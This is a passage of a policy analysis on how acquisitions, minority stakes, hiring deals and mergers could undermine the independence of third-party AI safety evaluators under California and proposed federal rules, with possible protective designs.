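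Under AB 1405, the evaluator would probably have to stop auditing the developer on the day the sale closed, because a reasonable person would expect a shareholder with $70 billion at stake to affect the evaluator's objectivity. But the evaluator applies that test to itself, and it would not have to report the sale under the registry rules that CalMatters reproduces, which don't require it to name its owners.

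Adding owners to the registry would be of limited help, because auditors have 90 days to report a change. If the sale closed on 1 March 2029, the evaluator would have until 30 May to report it. An audit could begin on 15 March and end on 15 May, 15 days before the evaluator had to tell the state about the new shareholder.

California's voluntary upper tier has a different gap. Under SB 813, the state must consider whether a designated verifier's operations or management depend on the company it assesses "or its affiliates". The enacted text doesn't define affiliates, and a 14 per cent shareholder may not be one.

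### Three other deals

| Deal | FRONTIER Act audit clause | FRONTIER Act licence | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider buys 30% of the evaluator | Probably allows the audit | Probably requires revocation | Probably forbids the audit, but requires no report of the sale |
| Cloud provider buys all of it | Probably allows the audit | Requires revocation, if cloud providers count as industry | Forbids the audit, but may require no report |
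| Developer hires the staff and leaves the company | Forbids the audit if nobody competent remains | Requires revocation if the evaluator can't carry out its plan | Forbids the audit if the remaining staff lack the skills |
| The client merges with a developer that owns 3% of the evaluator | Forbids the audit | Depends on whether 3% already cost the evaluator its licence | Forbids the audit if 3% would impair objectivity |

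If the cloud provider bought the whole evaluator, the audit clause still wouldn't clearly apply, because the developer and the evaluator would own no stake in each other. The clause would apply if the developer bought the evaluator itself. A developer that wanted a friendly auditor would therefore have a reason to let its largest investor buy the evaluator instead.

In a hiring deal, a company hires a start-up's staff and pays to use its technology without buying the start-up itself. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection AI's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff it hired, according to American Action Forum. Amazon hired Adept AI's founders and about 66 per cent of its employees. If a developer did this to its evaluator, no shares would change hands, so the ownership rules would not apply. The competence rules eventually would, because a verifier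 has to describe its staff's qualifications to get a licence, and one that had lost two thirds of its staff could hardly do what it had promised.

AB 1405 bars anyone taking part in an audit from negotiating for or accepting a job with the client. If a developer and its auditors agreed to a mass hiring in the middle of an audit, each of those auditors would be in breach. The developer could avoid this by waiting until the audit ends.

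When two developers merge, an evaluator can lose its independence without doing anything. If it audits one developer and the other owns 3 per cent of the evaluator, the merger makes its client its shareholder. A merger can also make an evaluator depend more on one client. If it earns 20 per cent of its income from each of five developers and two of them merge, it will earn 40 per cent from the merged company. None of these rules limits the share of income that may come from one client.

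A merger of developers can also bring more scrutiny. Two companies that each had $3 billion of revenue and spent $6 billion on AI development over three years would fall below the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The merged company would pass both thresholds and, once the licensing scheme was running, would have 90 days to retain a verifier.

### How many pairings are left

Deals also reduce the supply of eligible evaluators. Five developers, A to E, and four evaluators make 20 possible pairings. Developer E already owns 3 per cent of evaluator 4, so a rule that only bars an evaluator from assessing a client they have a conflict with permits 19. Then a cloud provider with a stake in A buys 30 per cent of evaluator 1, B buys evaluator 2, C hires everyone at evaluator 3, and D merges with E, though D and E each keep training their own models.

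| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Lost: shared owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | Lost: purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 3 | Lost: hiring | Lost: hiring | Lost: hiring | Lost: hiring | Lost: hiring |
| Evaluator 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost: merger | No from the start |

This assumes a rule that covers shared owners, as the FRONTIER Act's audit clause probably doesn't. A rule that demands independence from the whole industry removes far more:

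| Deal | Removed by a client-by-client rule | Left | Removed by an industry-wide rule | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deals | 1 | 19 | 5 | 15 |
| Cloud provider buys 30% of evaluator 1 | 1 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| B buys evaluator 2 | 1 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| C hires evaluator 3's staff | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| D and E merge | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 11 remaining pairings are unlikely to be used, because A, C, D and E are unlikely to show unreleased models to evaluator 2, which now belongs to a competitor. That leaves seven. A can use only evaluator 4, while D and E can use only evaluator 1. A would have no evaluator if evaluator 4 were fully booked, or if it specialised in biology when A needed someone to examine its coding agents.

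A would then ask for a waiver and have a good case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer without a verifier faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and section 5 allows no extra time to replace one that has lost its licence. A ten-week search could cost the developer $70 million for a problem it did not cause. An official could fine the developer anyway, suspend the duty to have a verifier, or let the conflicted evaluator continue temporarily. The last option is the easiest to defend at the time, since an assessment by people who know the company looks better than none. But each waiver makes the next purchase of an evaluator less risky for the buyer.

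An acquisition can also reduce the number of available evaluators without creating a conflict of interest. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’: Haize Labs sold* (Dina, 2026) reports that Beacon bought Haize Labs, a start-up that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, in September 2026 and planned to direct its work toward 45 software companies. Independence rules would give officials no reason to object to the sale, although it could leave frontier developers with one fewer evaluator to hire.

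### What merger law can do

Merger law lets authorities block a deal before it closes, which the AI rules do not. But the authorities have to know about the deal first, and most evaluators are too small for their mergers to require notification.

In the United States, companies need not report a deal worth $133.9 million or less, according to Mondaq (2026). Between that figure and $535.5 million, whether they must report also depends on the size of the companies. The test counts everything the buyer would hold after the deal, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), so minority stakes can qualify and a buyer can't avoid reporting just by splitting a purchase in two. But a 30 per cent stake is worth more than $133.9 million only if the whole evaluator is worth more than about $446 million. The cloud provider's $60 million purchase falls well below the threshold. A full purchase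 at $200 million would exceed it, but might still not have to be reported if the evaluator is small enough.

These firms' valuations can be low. Promptfoo's was about $85.5 million in its 2025 funding round, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). At that price, OpenAI could have bought the whole company without notifying the authorities. OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid, so the actual deal may have been large enough to report.

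Under the European Union's main turnover test, the European Commission reviews a merger if the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test lowers the second figure to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in three member states. An evaluator with a few dozen staff won't come close to either figure. The deal must also bring a lasting change of control, which a 30 per cent stake usually does only if it comes with veto rights or the other shareholders are too scattered to outvote its holder. Germany reviews purchases of stakes from 25 per cent, but normally only if the evaluator has substantial German sales or the deal is worth more than €400 million.

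Hiring deals are harder still to classify. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that no single rule settles when hiring a company's staff becomes an acquisition that the parties must report. Two months later, the agency's top antitrust official said that some of these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The FTC may issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The agencies can also investigate deals that nobody had to report, according to a guide on Mondaq, but by then the evaluator's staff may have worked for their new employer for months, and a court could not easily send them back.

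European authorities have been more willing to treat hiring as a merger. In 2024 both the European Commission and Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. The Commission then had to drop the matter because the EU's highest court ruled in another case that member states couldn't refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. The British authority cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

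That result points to a deeper problem than thresholds. A competition authority asks whether a deal will leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice, and the evaluator's customer is the developer. If a new owner makes the evaluator more lenient, the developer may be happy, while the harm falls on members of the public who never bought anything from either company. Authorities do treat a fall in quality as a harm, but they usually judge quality from the customer's point of view.

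Merger law would work better against a purchase that shut out rivals. If a cloud provider bought the only evaluator able to test for biological risks, the provider could refuse to let it serve developers that rented computers elsewhere. An authority might block the deal or make the buyer promise to serve everyone on equal terms. That promise would protect other developers' access to the evaluator, but it would not stop the evaluator from being lenient towards the developer that the cloud provider partly owns. Merger law would also be useful if two of the four evaluators tried to merge, because that would be an ordinary loss of competition.

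No American or European competition authority seems to have published a decision or guidance on who may own an AI evaluator. The present American agencies are unlikely to bring a hard case as their first. Technology deals kept clearing review in the first half of 2026, and Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes the environment as permissive. A judge has also struck down a rule that made companies provide much more information about their mergers. The government's appeal is on hold until 31 December, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The new Democratic Congress can hold hearings on particular deals but cannot order the agencies to challenge one.

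### Designs that could protect an evaluator

If competition law can't do the job, the protection has to come from the evaluator's own structure or from the body that licenses it. Six designs are available:

| Design | What it could stop | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit form | Purchases of shares | No shareholders to finance growth | The charity converts into a company, or its staff leave |
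| Ownership cap | Large stakes and full purchases | Fewer possible investors | Several companies each stay just under the cap |
| Veto share held by a trust | A sale that the trustees oppose | Investors pay less for the other shares | The trustees give in when money runs out |
| Advance approval of new owners | Any deal an official rejects | Delay | The official approves the deal on weak conditions |
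| Automatic loss of licence | Assessments after a forbidden deal | The developer loses its evaluator mid-assessment | Officials avoid declaring a breach |
| Reserve public evaluator | No deal, but it can replace a lost evaluator | Salaries and computers, needed or not | Budget cuts |

Being a nonprofit would protect METR from a takeover by the hypothetical cloud provider, but only while it remained a nonprofit. Apollo Research left its charitable sponsor and became a company for reasons unrelated to a takeover, and it could then take investors. A law could require a charity that converts to a company to give up its evaluator's licence and reapply.

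A single percentage is not enough to define an *ownership cap*. Berkshire Hathaway's average stake in Moody's was 16.4 per cent and Davis's was 6.9 per cent, so a 20 per cent cap would have allowed both and a 5 per cent cap neither. But six AI companies could each buy 4.9 per cent and together own 29.4 per cent, almost as much as the cloud provider in the example. The cap should therefore apply to the industry's combined holdings as well as to each company's. It should also count loans, options to buy shares and probably large grants of computing credits, because otherwise investors will use those instead.

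A *veto share* carries no right to profits, but lets its holder block a sale or a change to the company's charter. Trustees with no ties to the industry would hold it. A veto share is stronger than the reserved seat on Apollo's three-member board, because two directors can outvote one. If the evaluator is nearly bankrupt and the only offer is from a cloud provider, trustees who refuse may destroy the firm they are supposed to protect, and most would probably look for a reason to accept. They would find it easier to refuse if the trust had a reserve large enough to pay the staff for a year.

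Under *advance approval*, an official makes the same decision. British audit regulators already want early notice of changes in ownership, but as the Citicorp merger showed, notice is useful only if the regulator can refuse the change. An approval rule for evaluators should make the buyer show that the deal would leave the evaluator independent, and should cover any agreement to hire, say, a quarter of the evaluator's technical staff within a year. It should also set a short deadline for the decision, because a start-up with three months' cash can't wait six months to learn whether it may accept an investment.

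*Automatic loss of licence* works only if the trigger is automatic. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official must first find that a change compromised the verifier's independence, a judgement lawyers can dispute. A numerical threshold such as 5 per cent would leave less to argue about. After losing its licence, the evaluator could have 60 days to hand over its records, but nobody could issue new findings in its name. This would give the developer some continuity without allowing the two to five years that Citigroup had.

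A *reserve public evaluator* would make the other penalties credible, because an official could revoke a licence knowing that a replacement was ready. A team of 40 would cost $20 million a year if each person cost $500,000, including computers. The team could spend most of its time repeating a sample of the private evaluators' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would be a better use of its staff than waiting for emergencies, would keep them familiar with the newest models, and would make the team harder to abolish than one that appeared idle.

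None of the first three designs stops a hiring deal, since employees are free to leave, though advance approval might delay one. Contracts that forbid staff to join a developer for a year would work better in theory, but California, where many of these people live, doesn't enforce most such agreements. A law can still bar a developer from using any licensed evaluator whose staff it has recently hired in large numbers, but that would also punish the evaluator that lost them.

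### Would strict rules starve evaluators of capital?

Founders and investors have a serious objection to most of these rules. Investors in a start-up expect to sell their shares, and the most likely buyers of an AI evaluator are the companies the rules would exclude. Suppose investors think an evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of selling itself to a large technology company for $1 billion, and will otherwise be worth $150 million. Its expected value is $320 million. If the law forbids the sale, its expected value falls to $150 million. To raise $40 million, the founders would then have to give up about 27 per cent of the firm instead of 12.5 per cent, and some would start a different kind of company instead.

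A rule that removed conflicted shareholders could reduce the number of evaluators, and a shortage of evaluators leads to waivers. The rule could also favour consultancies like Accenture, which need no venture capital and do more business with developers than any start-up does. It would not be worthwhile if these conflicted consultancies were the only evaluators left.

But the $170 million lost in this example is the value of the chance to sell the evaluator to a company that shouldn't own it. Investors who paid for that chance would want the evaluator to stay attractive to such a buyer, so they would have a reason to discourage harsh reports on the buyer's models. The public therefore has reason not to want some of the lost capital.

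Evaluators could also replace part of that funding. A law requiring developers to buy assessments would give evaluators steadier income than they have now. Evaluators spend most of their income on staff, so they need less money up front than a chip factory does. Computing power is the main exception, but a government could lend it to licensed evaluators for particular tests. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million with no shares to offer, although an unknown firm could not count on doing the same.

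If the rule covered every fund with any stake in a developer, it would exclude much of the venture capital industry and perhaps most pension funds. A cap that applied only to companies that train models, their suppliers of computing power, and funds with a seat on a developer's board would leave many more investors. Insurers that cover developers might even want to invest in evaluators, since a lenient report could cost them far more in claims than their shares were worth.
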